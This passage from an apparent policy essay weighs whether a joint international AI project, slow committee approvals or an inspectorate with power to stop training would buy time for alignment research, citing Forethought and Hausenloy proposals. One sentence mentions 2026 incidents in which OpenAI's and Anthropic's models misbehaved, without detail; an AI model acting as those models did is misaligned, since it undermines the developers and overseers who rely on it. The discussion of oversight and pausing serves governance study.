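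Committees would often cause delays too early to give alignment research the time it needs. JET's members, for example, argued over the site before construction had started. A similar dispute over data centres would give alignment researchers more time with today's models but none with the AI systems MacAskill has in mind as researchers. Slow approvals could also add time once those systems exist, but this would help only if the systems working on alignment didn't have to wait for the same approvals.

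MacAskill sees bureaucracy as a drawback, so he isn't relying on it to provide the pause. He also now thinks a modest speed-up from AI research is more likely than he once did. If he is right, a delay of a few months at that stage would help less, since researchers would have more time anyway.

In a separate proposal, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill suggests that the joint project should have a monopoly only on the most dangerous kinds of large-scale AI, especially systems that can automate AI research. Companies could keep developing other kinds, and governments could pay for AI that helps with forecasting or policy advice. Decision-makers might then be better prepared when the dangerous systems arrived. The main risk, which he acknowledges, is that somebody could further train a permitted model into a prohibited one.

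Two other Forethought researchers, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, are much less sure that centralising would help. Their *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that its effect on racing between the United States and China is unclear. A single western project could combine everyone's computers and build a larger lead, which it could use to pause later. But China might respond by speeding up, and bureaucracy might reduce the lead.

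On this account, bureaucracy uses up the time a project would need for a pause. Suppose a single project would have had a 12-month lead, but slow decisions delay it by eight months. It can then pause for only four months before its rival catches up, which leaves it less time to be careful at the stage when care matters most.

Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. Having several companies can also help safety, because competitors scrutinise each other's systems. There was some support for this in 2026, when Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own incidents after OpenAI disclosed what its models had done. Hadshar and Davidson guess, with little confidence, that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

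Hausenloy and colleagues would answer that their consortium puts safety before speed. If the consortium may not proceed until it has proved its models safe, the milestone has no fixed date. Slow alignment research would then delay the project but not leave it less prepared, so the calculation at the start of this section no longer applies. But this works only while governments enforce the ban on everyone else and accept the wait. If they set a deadline after five years without a proof, the pace of alignment research would again affect how prepared the project is.

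Other critics of joint development would prefer governments to agree on limits and send inspectors to check that companies comply. They think the main things lacking are enforcement and political will, and that a new international laboratory would take years to set up and probably lag behind the companies. Inspection would also let alignment researchers keep using the models and computers they already have. Governments would need to supply only the authority to stop training.

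Hausenloy and colleagues object that inspecting a finished system may be too late, because it could become dangerous during training. But inspectors don't have to wait until training ends. MacAskill suggests testing models at regular intervals during training, or placing the international project's own supervisors inside companies. Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt a verifiable way of coordinating its pace "as soon as possible". An inspectorate would still need a way to order a stop, and if its member governments had to vote on each one, it could be as slow as a joint project's council.
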